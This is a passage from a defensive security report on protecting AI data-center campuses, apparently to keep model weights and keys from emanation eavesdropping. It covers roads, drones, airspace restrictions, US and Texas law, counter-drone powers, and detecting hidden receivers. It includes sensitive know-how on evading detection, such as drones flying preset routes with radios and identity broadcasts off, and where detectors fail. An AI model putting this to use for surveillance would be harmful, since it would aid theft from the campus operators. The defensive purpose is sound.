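A no-stopping rule is the cheapest remedy outside the fence. By the table's arithmetic, it reduces an eight-hour stay to a 14-second pass, which cuts the data a vehicle can collect by 33 dB. Achieving the same reduction through distance would require moving the road about 45 times farther away. The 33 dB figure assumes perfect enforcement. If police take half an hour to move a van on, the reduction is 12 dB. Private guards normally cannot enforce the rule on a public road, so the operator needs an agreement with the police or sheriff. A ditch or barrier that leaves nowhere to pull over would work at all hours, but neither it nor the rule protects a key on a fast link.

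Moving the road also helps against passing cars. A detour that took traffic from 100 metres to 500 metres away would weaken the signal by 14 dB. If the detour needed a mile and a half of new road, it would cost about $4.5 million at an assumed $3 million a mile, plus the land. It would also lengthen local trips for school buses, ambulances and tractors.

Closing a public road requires the consent of the public body that controls it. At Abilene, FM 2404 belongs to the state highway system, so the city or county could not close it alone. A developer that owns the land on both sides of a minor road has a better chance of getting it closed, especially if nobody else needs it for access. The developer may want the closure anyway to join its parcels.

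A road closed to vehicles can still be open to pedestrians. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the US government closed Pennsylvania Avenue to traffic in front of the White House because it feared vehicle bombs, but people could still walk there. That makes sense against a bomb too heavy to carry. To keep out receivers, an operator would need the public right of way to end completely, so that the old road became private land that its guards could search.

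## Drones and the space above the campus

A drone can carry a receiver close to a data hall without needing a road, trailer or neighbouring barn. Most small drones in the United States may fly no higher than 400 feet (about 120 metres), as the federal aviation regulator explains in a proposed rule on drone flights (FAA, 2026). A receiver hovering over the hall can therefore be within about 120 metres of it, whether the operator owns 100 metres of surrounding land or 10 kilometres. For this reason, the inspectable space includes the air above the campus as well as the land around it.

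### What height does to buffer land

In open air, a signal is about 18 dB stronger at 120 metres than at 1 kilometre. On a power-limited link, a drone 120 metres overhead could therefore receive data about 70 times as fast as a receiver at the edge of a kilometre-wide buffer. Widening a hall's buffer from 100 metres to a kilometre weakens the signal at the nearest ground receiver by 20 dB, but the drone still receives a signal only about 2 dB weaker than a ground receiver would at 100 metres.

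The drone's 18 dB advantage over the receiver at 1 kilometre may be too low, because a signal going straight up avoids most of the extra loss that Shen and colleagues measured near the ground. If signals around a campus faded as steeply as in their outdoor tests, the advantage would be about 35 dB.

Placing racks in the middle of a hall also protects them less against drones than against receivers on the ground. A drone can get within 120 metres of a rack at the centre of the 500-metre hall, while an outsider on the ground beyond a 100-metre buffer can get no closer than 350 metres. The shorter distance gives the drone a 9 dB advantage.

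A hall's crowd noise also protects less from above, because an antenna overhead can cover part of the hall instead of all of it. An antenna with a 90-degree view, 120 metres up, covers a circle 240 metres across, which is less than a fifth of the 500-metre hall's area. If the servers are spread evenly and their signals are unrelated, that cuts the crowd noise by about 7 dB.

A drone that lands is worse for the defender than one that stays in the air. On the roof of a one-storey hall, it might be 10 metres from a rack, where a signal in open air is 40 dB stronger than at 1 kilometre. Several experimental channels with ranges too short to matter at the fence become relevant at this distance. Guri's memory channel worked at 7 metres and Xiao and colleagues' GPU radio channel at 14, although neither signal had to pass through a roof.

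### Flight time, antennas and noise

Small battery-powered drones typically fly for about half an hour, or less with a heavy load. A receiver collects as much in half an hour at 120 metres as in 35 hours at 1 kilometre. One hidden at 1 kilometre for four weeks would collect the same amount as 19 such flights, with much less risk of discovery after the first day. The hidden receiver is therefore the greater threat to a terabyte of weights, but one flight may be enough to collect a key, even at the speed of Shen and colleagues' slowest link.

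A drone can listen for much longer if it lands, because its motors use nearly all the power in flight. For example, a landed drone with 50 watt-hours to spare and a receiver that draws 5 watts could listen for ten hours. From 10 metres away in open air, it would collect about 150 times as much signal energy in that time as the receiver at 1 kilometre would in four weeks.

Antenna size is a more serious handicap. Kuhn's 16 dBi antenna group suits a van much better than a small drone. If the drone carries a 2 to 6 dBi antenna, like those in the long-range experiments, its 18 dB advantage over a van at 1 kilometre shrinks to between 4 and 8 dB in open air. Until the drone lands, its motor controllers also add noise, especially at low frequencies, by switching large currents close to the antenna.

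People are poor at noticing a hovering drone, although it is visible and audible. The FAA considers drones hard to see or hear without technical help, even at low altitude. On an AI campus, guards would also have to hear the propellers over the cooling fans.

### Whether roofs leak more than walls

No one appears to have published a measurement of how much the roof of an AI hall weakens radio signals. Many large industrial buildings have roofs of profiled steel sheet, which should weaken them more than brick or concrete block would if the sheets make good electrical contact with one another.

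A roof's weak points are its openings. Vents that draw in or expel air through the roof face the drone directly and, like air intakes in a wall, can let higher-frequency signals through. Liquid cooling reduces the need for large air openings but requires more pipes through the building's shell. Whether a roof leaks more or less than the walls could therefore vary from hall to hall.

An operator can measure how much signal escapes through the roof by putting a test transmitter among the racks and flying its own drone over the building with a calibrated receiver. The roof has to provide 18 dB of attenuation to make a signal at 120 metres as weak as it would be at 1 kilometre in open air. If the receiver lands on the roof, the requirement rises to 40 dB, which is far less than a 94-106 enclosure provides but more than an ordinary roof with vents is likely to.

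### Drones that have received signals from buildings

Most public demonstrations involved light or Wi-Fi, both easier to receive than a server's stray emissions. In *LED-it-GO* (2017), Guri, Zadov and Elovici used malicious software to flicker a computer's hard-drive light and showed a drone recording it through an office window. Cameras received up to about 120 bits per second, and a dedicated light sensor up to 4,000. At 120 bits per second, a camera would receive a 256-bit key in about two seconds. The method needs a view of the light, which a drone outside a windowless data hall doesn't have.

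In 2015, researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design used a phone on a drone to find unsecured wireless printers in tall buildings and intercept documents meant for them. Abedi and Vasisht's Wi-Peep system, published in 2022, used a small drone flown around a house to locate the Wi-Fi devices inside to within about a metre. The hardware cost about $20. The drone sent messages that Wi-Fi devices answer automatically, even when they come from unfamiliar devices, so a defender could have detected its transmissions.

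A real intrusion the same year followed a similar pattern. The Register reported in October 2022 that a US financial firm had found two modified drones on its roof, one carrying a device for impersonating Wi-Fi networks and the other a small computer and a 4G modem. The account came from Greg Linares, a security researcher who had not worked on the investigation. Staff found the drones after noticing odd activity on the company's internal network and tracing the Wi-Fi signal, two clues that a passive receiver would not have produced.

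None of these tests shows that a drone can read a server's accidental radio emissions, and no public experiment appears to have shown it. The closest evidence is the ground tests with a whip antenna, which is light enough for a drone to carry. The Wi-Fi methods would pick up nothing from halls that follow the SL5 Task Force's rule of wired equipment only, but they might pick up plenty from the campus offices and the contractors' trailers.

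### Confirmed incidents at data centers

The confirmed drone incidents at data centers in 2026 were attacks. *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, links to the publication's earlier reports that Iranian drones had damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and affected a third in Bahrain. Nothing in that coverage suggests that the drones collected signals, and there is little reason to put a receiver on a drone built to explode on impact.

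Other drone flights over American infrastructure look more like photography or sabotage. The FAA lists a drone near a Louisiana pipeline in 2021 whose operator had taken pictures, and several drones over a Louisiana chemical plant at night in 2022. It also lists a drone found near a Pennsylvania substation in 2020 trailing thick copper wire, apparently to cause a short circuit. The FAA says there is no comprehensive government database of such events.

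As far as can be established, there is no public case from 2025 or 2026 of a drone collecting emanations from a data center. The lack of reported cases is weak reassurance, because a drone with a receiver looks much like a drone with a camera from the ground, and guards who see one leave will seldom learn what it carried.

### Closing the airspace

A landowner in the United States does not control the navigable airspace above the property. Congress gave the public a right to fly through it and assigned the FAA to regulate it. According to Venable's *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026), a private company that wants a flight restriction over its site must currently find a government sponsor.

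In section 2209 of a 2016 law, Congress told the agency to create a direct route. The proposed rule came out in May 2026, and comments closed on July 6. It was still a proposal in late August, when Swisher (2026), in *Drones are the next big security challenge for critical infrastructure*, urged utilities to prepare for it. Swisher works for a company that sells drone detection. No final rule appears to have followed by early December.

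Under the proposal, a restriction would normally extend no higher than 400 feet and no farther out than the property line. A data center could apply if its loss or compromise could do debilitating damage to national security, or if its failure could badly affect several other sectors. Internet exchanges, and data centers located with them, could also apply if they carry at least a terabit per second. An AI campus holding frontier weights could argue that it meets the national security criterion. An air-gapped training site would have difficulty meeting the traffic criterion because it sends almost nothing to the outside world.

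Some campuses may also be able to seek a restriction through their substations. In the Texas grid region, substations of 345 kilovolts or more could qualify as energy facilities, and one of Abilene's two substations is that large. But each application covers one facility, and the FAA intends to restrict the smallest practicable area around what needs protection, so a restriction over the substation might not cover the data halls. Everyone with a legal interest in the land, including tenants and easement holders, would have to agree before the agency processed the request, so one reluctant tenant could hold up the application on a campus with several major occupants.

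The standard restriction would also let many commercial drones, flying under several sets of FAA rules, cross the site if their operators broadcast their identity, notified the site and took the shortest practicable time. A drone crossing directly overhead at 120 metres and 15 metres per second collects as much data as one hovering there for about 25 seconds. That is about 31 bits on Shen and colleagues' slow link. It is more than 400 kilobytes, or thousands of keys, on a link at the theoretical maximum for a source at the US legal limit behind a roof that blocks 20 dB.

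A stricter "special" restriction would require permission from both the FAA and the government agency responsible for the site to fly there. It would last five years, and flying in the area could be a crime if the FAA designated it as national defence airspace. Private sites could qualify with the backing of a federal security or intelligence agency or the Department of War, or at the FAA administrator's discretion. This is the version worth pursuing for an AI developer that already works with such an agency.

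Neither kind of restriction physically blocks drones. The FAA concedes that a restriction would not necessarily deter someone with malicious intent, and experience with temporary restrictions supports that. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports that officials had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around US World Cup venues by June 20, nine days after the tournament began. Most of these were probably due to carelessness. Still, a restriction reduces innocent drone traffic, which makes the remaining drones easier to assess.

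### A Texas law that covers reception

States may not regulate aviation safety or the efficient use of airspace, but they can pass other laws that affect drones, such as privacy and trespass laws. In Texas, Chapter 423 of the Government Code makes it an offence to use a drone to capture an image of private property with intent to conduct surveillance. This law fits emanations unusually well because it defines "image" to include the capture of sound waves and of electromagnetic waves beyond visible light.

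Read literally, that covers a drone recording a data hall's radio emissions. Texas therefore seems to forbid recording them from the air, although no federal statute clearly forbids recording them from a neighbour's barn. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit rejected journalists' challenge to the law, including their argument that federal law overrode its ban on low flights over listed infrastructure. The basic offence carries only a small fine, so the law is useful to a campus in Abilene mainly because it gives police a reason to find the pilot and examine the drone.

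### Who may stop a drone

Until recently, only a few federal departments had clear authority to jam, seize or destroy a drone. The Safer Skies Act, part of the defence authorization law for fiscal year 2026, extended similar powers to state and local police and prison staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes the interim rule that put the Act into effect in July.

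Officers need one of two certificates. The first, earned through a free online course, allows them to detect and track drones and warn their pilots, using equipment that could otherwise break surveillance law. The second allows them to disrupt or bring down a drone, and requires a two-week residential course at an FBI centre in Alabama. By July 1, the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. A rural county sheriff is unlikely to have one of these officers, but agencies may help each other, and a critical infrastructure site can have a standing plan approved for up to a year.

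The rule limits these powers to officers and employees of the agencies and excludes contractors (DHS and DOJ, 2026), so company guards cannot use them. An operator could pay for a county's equipment if the county agreed, but an officer with the right certificate would have to operate it.

The rule also requires that officer to have grounds for considering the particular aircraft a credible threat, based on something happening at the time. The listed grounds include unauthorized surveillance of a site that the law protects from surveillance, and using a drone to gain access to lawfully protected information. A trade secret might count as such information, but nobody on the ground can see a passive receiver operating. Flying in restricted airspace is also listed and is much easier to observe, so a section 2209 restriction would help a campus mostly by giving police a visible violation to act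 on.

CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, has asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reconsider its counter-drone decisions, arguing that one of them conflicts with the commission's own interpretation of jamming (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions*, 2026). The local powers expire at the end of 2031 (FCC, 2026).

For private operators, the most detailed official guidance is still an advisory by FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS (2020). Its list of agencies with counter-drone powers is out of date, but the Safer Skies Act gave private companies no such powers. Damaging an aircraft, including a drone, is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Jamming a drone or taking over its controls can break several other laws.

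Even detecting a drone can be legally risky. Radar, cameras and microphones raise few problems under surveillance law because they do not intercept communications. A radio detector that decodes the link between drone and pilot may violate the Wiretap Act or the Pen/Trap Statute, which covers the addressing and signalling data around a message. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Guide for the Science of Counter UAS Operations*, private entities cannot use the exceptions to the Pen/Trap Statute. Perversely, a guard who decodes a spy's control link is intercepting a real communication, while the spy who records a server's emanations may have a defence under the Wiretap Act because nobody meant to communicate through them.

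| Action | Private campus operator | Certified local police |
|---|---|---|
| Watch with cameras or microphones | Generally allowed | Allowed |
| Use radar | Allowed, with a radio licence where required | Allowed, on the same condition |
| Receive a drone's broadcast identity | Generally allowed | Allowed |
| Decode the control link | Legally risky | Allowed with the detection certificate |
| Jam or take control | Not allowed | Allowed against a credible threat, with the mitigation certificate and approved equipment |
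| Net, ram or shoot down | Not allowed | Allowed on the same conditions, if proportionate |

Impact Drones, a San Francisco start-up, planned to begin trial deliveries of interceptor drones for data centers in the third quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews. The drones would launch automatically from sealed containers on the site. A private campus operator in the United States that used one to ram an intruding drone would probably be committing the crime of damaging an aircraft.

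Britain sets similar limits on private operators but can draw wider zones. Since January 2024, unauthorized drones have been barred from flying within 400 metres of closed prisons in England and Wales. A drone at a height of 120 metres would receive a signal about 11 dB weaker from 400 metres to the side than from directly overhead. A 2021 Act lets British police order a pilot to land, but a private site may not jam or bring down the drone. The government named data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, though it does not appear to have given them a zone like the prisons'. The FAA has asked for comments on whether American restrictions should ever extend past the property line, a change that would most benefit compact sites such as Colossus 1.

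### Finding a drone

Detectors look for a drone's radio signals, its radar reflection, its appearance or its sound.

| Method | Main weakness on an AI campus | Drone on a preset route with its radio off |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Depends on the drone transmitting | No control signal to detect |
| Radar | Small, low targets resemble birds, and tall structures block the view | Can still detect it |
| Camera | Needs a clear view and has to point the right way | Can still detect it |
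| Acoustic | Fans, chillers and generators mask propeller noise | Can still detect it at short range |

Independent results are scarce and not very encouraging. When the FAA evaluated commercial detectors at US airports in 2016 and 2017, crowded radio spectrum made drones harder, and sometimes impossible, to detect, and some systems mistook other moving objects for drones. According to the four agencies' 2020 advisory, the FAA had also seen significant differences between sellers' claims and real performance. The products have improved since, and a rural campus has less radio traffic than an airport. But no recent public test appears to compare all four methods on the same flights near a data center, so any ranking of them is partly a guess.

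Radar is the usual choice for wide areas, but Hale (2026), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure from Drones*, describes it as somewhat ineffective against drones because they are small and fly low. Hale reports that a team at Rowan University in New Jersey instead listens for the radio link between drone and pilot, and uses AI to identify the type of drone and estimate where both are. The team is still recording the signals of different drones at stadiums and campuses, and Hale gives no detection rates. The main advantage of the radio method is that it can help find the pilot, because police can arrest a person much more easily than they can bring down an aircraft.

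That advantage disappears if the drone has no radio link. A drone can follow a stored route, receive satellite navigation signals without transmitting, and record the signals it collects to a disk. A spy would also switch off the identity broadcast that US rules require. Radio detectors could then find only the drone's faint electrical noise, and there may be no pilot nearby. Jamming the control link would not stop the drone either. An operator whose only detector is the identity receiver that the FAA would require of applicants will miss this drone, because the receiver detects only drones that broadcast their identity.

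A campus that can afford two systems could sensibly pair radar, which notices a flying object, with a camera, which identifies it. Neither depends on decoding anyone's communications. Microphones are a much weaker option near the noise of the cooling plant but might help on the quiet side of a large buffer. The buffer also has some value because a drone that has to cross a kilometre of watched land at 15 metres per second gives the guards about 67 seconds of warning. They can record its path and send someone to check the roofs for anything it left behind.

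### Aircraft and satellites

A drone restriction would not apply to aircraft with a pilot on board. The FAA notes that helicopters and small aeroplanes routinely fly as low as 500 feet (152 metres), which is one reason it proposes to cap the restrictions at 400 feet. An aircraft at 500 feet receives a signal only 2 dB weaker than a drone at its normal ceiling does, and it can carry a much larger antenna and stay for hours. A private campus operator cannot order the aircraft away, although it is easier to notice and trace than a drone, as happened with the photographers who flew over DuPont's plant.

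A campus operator has even less control over satellites, but they are much farther from the racks. A signal is 54 dB weaker at 500 kilometres, in low orbit, than at 1 kilometre. To make up the difference at 1 GHz, a satellite would need a dish nearly 200 metres across, and the satellite would be in view for only minutes at a time.

A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, stays over the same part of the Earth and can listen continuously. Outside analysts believe that the largest American eavesdropping satellites have dishes about 100 metres across. A dish that size could in theory receive about 10 bits per second from the unshielded source in the one-kilometre example, or a tenth of a bit per second through a roof that blocks 20 dB. Even at the lower rate, a 256-bit key would take only about 43 minutes. In practice, the dish would also pick up every other computer,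 phone and transmitter on nearby frequencies in an area more than 100 kilometres wide, and their combined noise would almost certainly drown out one server's signal. Satellites are better for photographing a campus than for listening to it, and buffer land doesn't hinder either.

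## Finding unauthorized receivers near the fence

A receiver hidden in the grass outside a fence can stay for weeks, while drones and vans have to leave eventually. If it only receives and records, a guard who scans for radio transmissions will not find it. The defender has to look for faint side effects of its electronics, for the box and its battery, or for the person who brings them.

### What can expose a silent receiver

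Most radio receivers contain a local oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal to mix with the incoming one. A little of that signal escapes, often through the antenna. The clock and memory chips in a digital recorder also radiate faintly. Like the eavesdropper, the defender is trying to pick up emanations, but from a much smaller source than a data hall.

The receiver also needs power. If it draws 5 watts, it uses about 3.4 kilowatt-hours in four weeks, which takes roughly 17 kilograms of lithium batteries. A metal detector can find a battery pack that size more easily than a bare circuit board, but only within about a metre. A solar panel weighs less but must be open to the sky, so a camera overhead can see it.

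Nearly all of that power turns into heat. If the box is 30 centimetres underground, 5 watts would warm the surface directly above it by a little under 1°C after several days. A thermal camera can detect a tenth of that, but stones, damp patches and animal burrows cause larger differences. Comparing images of the same ground from different nights would work better than a single survey.

Burying a receiver changes the colour of the soil and damages plants, and the marks can last for months. Ground-penetrating radar may show the receiver's box, especially in dry sand, but wet clay absorbs the pulses.

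Whoever plants a receiver also has to retrieve the data. A four-week recording of a 1 MHz band fills about 5 terabytes, which would take more than six weeks to send over a 10 megabit-per-second mobile link, so they would probably have to come back for the disk. A receiver that decodes a covert channel on the spot has much less to send, and an encryption key fits in one short message. Monitoring for unfamiliar modems near the fence is still cheap and worth doing, but detecting none is weak evidence that no receiver is there.

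### Detector vans and Operation RAFTER

British officials searched for receivers in the 1950s because households needed a licence to own one. According to Hansard (1952), the Post Office's television detector sensed the magnetic field of the coils that steered the picture beam, often from 100 feet (30 metres) or more. Brick walls made almost no difference because the field's frequency was so low.

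The next generation of detector cars detected oscillator leakage instead. *A New Detection System for Television and V.H.F. Radio Receivers* (Burling and Fenning, 1963) describes an estate car with a rotating roof antenna that gave bearings accurate to about 5 degrees. It could often detect signals from several hundred yards away, and the paper's other figures support that range. A British standard allowed television sets to leak 20 microvolts per metre at 10 metres in the broadcast bands, and the car could detect about 1 microvolt per metre. Field strength in open air is inversely proportional to distance, so a set at the limit would be detectable from about 200 metres.

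Modern receivers leak less, and it is doubtful how well the later TV detector vans worked. *Ghostbuster* (Chaman, Wang and colleagues, 2018) cites reports that no TV licence prosecution ever relied on a van's detections.

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, used the same principle against Soviet agents, who received coded messages by short-wave radio. MI5 officer Peter Wright began Operation RAFTER in the spring of 1958, according to the University of Warwick's *Peter Wright and MI5 begin "Operation Rafter"*. That March, while his team was monitoring the Soviet embassy in London, a strong transmission from a passing MI5 car changed the signal leaking from a receiver inside the embassy. This showed that the embassy was listening to MI5's frequencies, and the team realised it could transmit on purpose and watch for the same reaction.

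Finding agents in the field was much harder. Cars, household radios and televisions interfered. In his memoir, Wright described a failed van search through back streets for a receiver. MI5 later concluded that the receiver had also been in a vehicle. The Royal Air Force also flew detection equipment over Britain, but the government ended the flights in 1963 because they found little and cost more each year.

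The range at which a receiver can be detected depends heavily on its design. In *Agent Hazard in the Super-Het*, a declassified CIA article, Angelicchio writes that a detector might have to be within inches of a transistor set built for agents, but could pick up a badly designed valve radio from two miles away on the ground or twenty from an aircraft. Angelicchio adds that licence inspectors had an easier job than spy hunters because they could predict the times, places and frequencies. An AI campus operator that has measured which frequencies its halls leak on can predict some of this and search first for receivers tuned to those frequencies, although a covert channel might use others.

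### Modern leakage detectors

Manco-Vásquez, Ibáñez and colleagues observe in *Detection of radio receivers* that detecting receivers has attracted much less research than detecting transmitters. The best-documented attempt is *Ghostbuster*, in which Chaman and colleagues used several antennas to cancel out nearby Wi-Fi traffic, then looked for leakage from receivers' oscillators. In an office building, they detected software radios up to 5 metres away with more than 95 percent accuracy, and Wi-Fi cards up to 1 metre away with 89 percent accuracy.

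In one test with software radios, *Ghostbuster* reported a receiver about 2 percent of the time when there was none, and missed a single receiver about 2 percent of the time. With Wi-Fi cards, the false alarm rate was about 5 percent and the miss rate about 7 percent. *Ghostbuster* also cannot tell a spy's receiver from a legitimate one, so the defender has to know how many receivers should be there, which is easier in an empty field than in an office.

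Open ground might also extend the range. With no other transmissions, leakage from a software radio was about 10 dB above the noise at 14 metres after a hundredth of a second of recording. Recording for a full second could add 20 dB, which would put the leakage 24 dB above the 6 dB that Chaman and colleagues counted as a detection. That margin could extend the range to about 220 metres if the leakage fades with the square of distance, or about 55 metres if it fades as steeply as signals did in the outdoor covert-channel tests. Nobody appears to have tested this beside a data center, and a purpose-built receiver could leak far less than the commercial radios in the experiment.

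The published figures suggest that a listener can pick up signals from much farther away than a detector can find the receiver. In the LoRa experiments, Sun and colleagues used a software radio to receive a video cable's signals from 132 metres away, 26 times the distance at which *Ghostbuster* reliably detected a software radio.

Some detectors provoke a reaction from the receiver. Shen and Huang's *EarFisher* sends bait traffic over a wireless network and looks for radiation from an eavesdropper's memory as it stores the messages. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, reports a range of up to 25 metres for this method, including through walls. The method may not work on a receiver that records a data hall's emanations, because such a receiver stores everything it picks up at a constant rate and bait would not change its workload.

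Researchers have since concentrated on hidden cameras, which share many components with a recording receiver. In *Eye of Sauron*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) flashed a light to make cameras process more data, then looked for the extra radiation from their memory. After four flashes, they detected all 50 cameras they tested, and the range could exceed 20 metres even with obstacles. The flash would not affect a radio receiver, because it has no lens.

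RFScan, which Sun, Givehchian and Bharadia describe in *Revealing Hidden IoT Devices through Passive Detection, Fingerprinting, and Localization*, requires no stimulus. It records the normal radio background of a room, then subtracts it from later recordings to reveal the clock signals of any new device. The 14 test devices included cameras, microphones and radio sensors. Detection was about 95 percent accurate, but the range in an office was about 3 metres for one camera and 50 centimetres for one microphone. The subtraction method suits a fence well because an operator could record the background at fixed points before sensitive work begins and look for new signals afterwards. However, a campus that keeps adding buildings would need to update the recordings often.

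*SpyDir* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved on the next step, finding the device. Its handheld antenna array located hidden cameras to within 20 centimetres on average and could give a useful direction from up to 3.6 metres away.

| Detector | Target | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ghostbuster* (Chaman and colleagues) | Software radio | 5 m | Over 95% accurate |
| *Ghostbuster* (Chaman and colleagues) | Wi-Fi card | 1 m | 89% accurate |
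| *EarFisher* (Shen and Huang) | Wi-Fi eavesdropper, with bait | Up to 25 m | Works through walls |
| *Eye of Sauron* (Zhang and colleagues) | Camera, with flashing light | Over 20 m | All 50 cameras after four flashes |
| RFScan (Sun, Givehchian and Bharadia) | Cameras, microphones, radio sensors | 0.5 to 3 m in an office | About 95% accurate |
| *SpyDir* (Chen and colleagues) | Camera | Up to 3.6 m | Located to about 20 cm |

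Only the first three rows concern radio eavesdropping receivers, and all three targets were listening to wireless communications. Metal casing also weakens the leakage. When Sun, Givehchian and Bharadia covered devices in aluminium, the signals became fainter but did not disappear, because the covering was incomplete.

### Junction detectors

A non-linear junction detector can find electronics that are switched off. It transmits at one frequency and checks for signals returned at two and three times that frequency. Semiconductor junctions in a chip distort the wave and return a little of it at both multiples, most strongly at twice the frequency. Rusty metal joints also return both, but usually more strongly at three times the frequency, which helps the user tell them from electronics. A chain-link fence has thousands of metal joints, so false responses are likely close to it.

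The range is typically a metre or less, and increasing the transmitter power extends it only slightly. The outgoing wave weakens with the square of distance. The chip's response at twice the frequency is proportional to the square of the power that reaches it, and the returning wave weakens with the square of distance again. The received signal therefore falls with the sixth power of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to a sixty-fourth. Doubling the range takes eight times the transmitter power, and increasing it from 1 metre to 100 would take a million times the original power.

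Avalanche rescuers use the same principle to find skiers from as far as 80 metres away through air, but the skiers wear reflectors designed to respond. The survey *To See or Not to See* (2025) describes a detector that sends a steady tone to provoke a response from a super-regenerative receiver, a simple type used in cheap remote controls. Chaman and colleagues note that work on such probing methods has mostly concerned receivers that trigger explosives, at frequencies below 500 MHz. The results may not apply to a modern digital recorder.

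### Sensing the person who plants the device

A person is a much larger target than a receiver and has to cross open ground at least once. Several kinds of sensor can detect that crossing.

A buried optical fibre can act as a long row of vibration sensors. A unit at one end sends laser pulses along it, and footsteps or digging slightly change the light that scatters back. One cable can cover the whole boundary of a large campus and locate a disturbance to within about 10 metres. Lorries, construction and large cooling fans also shake the ground, so the system is difficult to tune on an AI campus.

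Ground surveillance radar can follow a walking person for a kilometre or more across open fields, but trees and dips in the land can block it. Thermal cameras detect a warm body at night from hundreds of metres away, with less range in fog or heavy rain. Patrols can check sensor alerts and notice things the sensors aren't programmed to find, but they see each stretch of ground only briefly.

Independent performance figures are scarce. US nuclear security guidance commonly calls for perimeter sensors to detect at least 90 percent of test intruders, with 95 percent statistical confidence. A test team can demonstrate this with 29 detections in 29 attempts. Passing this acceptance test gives little evidence of how a sensor will perform after two winters.

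False alarms are more common in the field. In 2005 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that more than 90 percent of the sensor alerts Border Patrol agents responded to were false alarms. On the south-west border, about 2 percent of alerts led to an arrest. Those sensors stood on open land with ordinary traffic, and most had no camera to show agents what had set them off.

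A camera makes alarms quicker to check because a guard can do it on a screen. Suppose a 10-kilometre boundary has 100 sensor zones, and each produces one false alarm a week. That is 5,200 false alarms a year, compared with perhaps two real visits. At one minute per alarm, the checks take about 87 hours a year. The greater danger is that a guard who has dismissed 2,000 alarms caused by deer may get bored and also dismiss the first one caused by a person.

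Dogs can help with searching as well as guarding. Police in Connecticut trained dogs to find hidden phones and memory cards by the smell of a chemical common in electronics. There appear to be no public figures on how accurately dogs find electronics buried outdoors. Tadeusz Jezierski and colleagues reported in 2014 that trained Polish police dogs searching for drugs gave correct alerts 87.7 percent of the time and false ones 5.3 percent. A sealed box buried in wet soil would probably be harder for dogs to find.

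### What people have found

The closest public parallel to a receiver outside an AI campus is a device reported near Iran's Fordow uranium enrichment plant. In September 2012 The Sunday Times, citing Western intelligence sources, reported that a fake rock near the plant had exploded when Revolutionary Guards disturbed it. The sources said it could intercept data from the plant's computers. The Guards were checking the plant's data and telephone links at the time, so the device may have tapped a cable instead of receiving emanations through the air.

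In the early 1970s the CIA hid a solar-powered receiver in an artificial tree stump in woods near a Soviet air base outside Moscow. According to the International Spy Museum, the device collected the base's communications and relayed them to a satellite until the KGB found it. The case shows that an intelligence service will leave expensive equipment beside a guarded site, although the base's deliberate transmissions were far easier to intercept than unintended emanations.

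Other finds had different purposes. In 2023 Polish counter-intelligence broke up a group that had hidden cameras along railway lines to watch military aid going to Ukraine. Foreign agents have also used radio sets to communicate with their own side. The Science Museum in London has displayed one that someone dug up near Aberystwyth in Wales in the early 1960s. In 1998 Swiss authorities used a defector's information to search a wood near Fribourg for a KGB radio cache, and its booby trap exploded when they fired a water cannon at it.

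A history published by the US Department of Defense describes a Soviet bug inside another country's embassy. People with no technical training could install it quickly, and conventional methods failed to detect it. Guards could easily miss a receiver in the woods near the fence, since even trained searchers could miss a device in an office.

None of these cases involved a confirmed receiver for computer emanations. Where the accounts explain how a device was found, it was more often through informants or chance than through instruments. The two explosions also show why a guard who finds an odd box or rock should leave it alone, move people away and call the police.

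### Searching 100 hectares

A strip 100 metres wide along a 10-kilometre boundary covers 1 square kilometre. The time to search it depends on the width of each pass and the walking speed. The speeds here are assumptions for fairly clear ground.

| Method | Width of each pass | Speed | Time for 100 hectares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction detector | 1 m | 0.5 km/h | 2,000 hours |
| Leakage detector, 1 m range | 2 m | 1 km/h | 500 hours |
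| Leakage detector, 5 m range | 10 m | 1 km/h | 100 hours |
| People looking | 5 m per person | 2 km/h | 100 hours |
| Drone with a camera | 50 m | 18 km/h | 1.1 hours |

Five people working eight hours a day would need 50 working days to complete one sweep with the junction detector, longer than the four weeks a planted receiver might stay in place. At an assumed $50 per person per hour, the sweep would cost $100,000. A visual search would take the same team two and a half days and cost $5,000, but it can easily miss a buried or well-disguised box.

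False alarms slow a search with leakage detectors further. Covering the strip with a detector that has a 5-metre range takes at least 12,700 measurements. At *Ghostbuster*'s 2 percent false-alarm rate, searchers would investigate about 250 spots with no receiver. Repeating measurements would eliminate many of these false alarms but would take more time.

A device that one search misses stays until a later search finds it. If searches take place every T days and each has a probability p of finding the device, the average time it can listen is:

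listening time = T × (1/p − ½)

If each weekly search finds half of the devices present, a device stays in place for 10.5 days on average. Raising the detection rate to 90 percent cuts the average to 4.3 days.

How quickly a search must find a receiver depends on what is being stolen and how much signal the walls block. At 100 metres, an unshielded source at the US legal limit could in theory leak a terabyte of weights in about five days, so even a good weekly search might be too slow. A wall that blocks 20 dB extends that to more than a year, long enough for even a mediocre search to stop the theft. An encryption key can leak in three and a half minutes even over a very slow link, which is too fast for any search.

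The operator can search distant ground less often, since a receiver there needs longer to collect the same amount. Suppose searchers around a hall 500 metres on a side check the ground 100 metres away every day, and ground farther out at intervals that grow with the square of distance, up to every 100 days at 1 kilometre. They would cover about 32 hectares a day, compared with 491 if they checked all of that land daily. Searching the 32 hectares by eye would take four people and cost about $600,000 a year.

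### Clearing the ground or catching the visit

Searches can find devices that sensors miss, such as one that was there before the sensors were installed or one that an insider or a drone left behind. Sensors respond within seconds, faster than any search, and may lead guards to a person whom the police can question.

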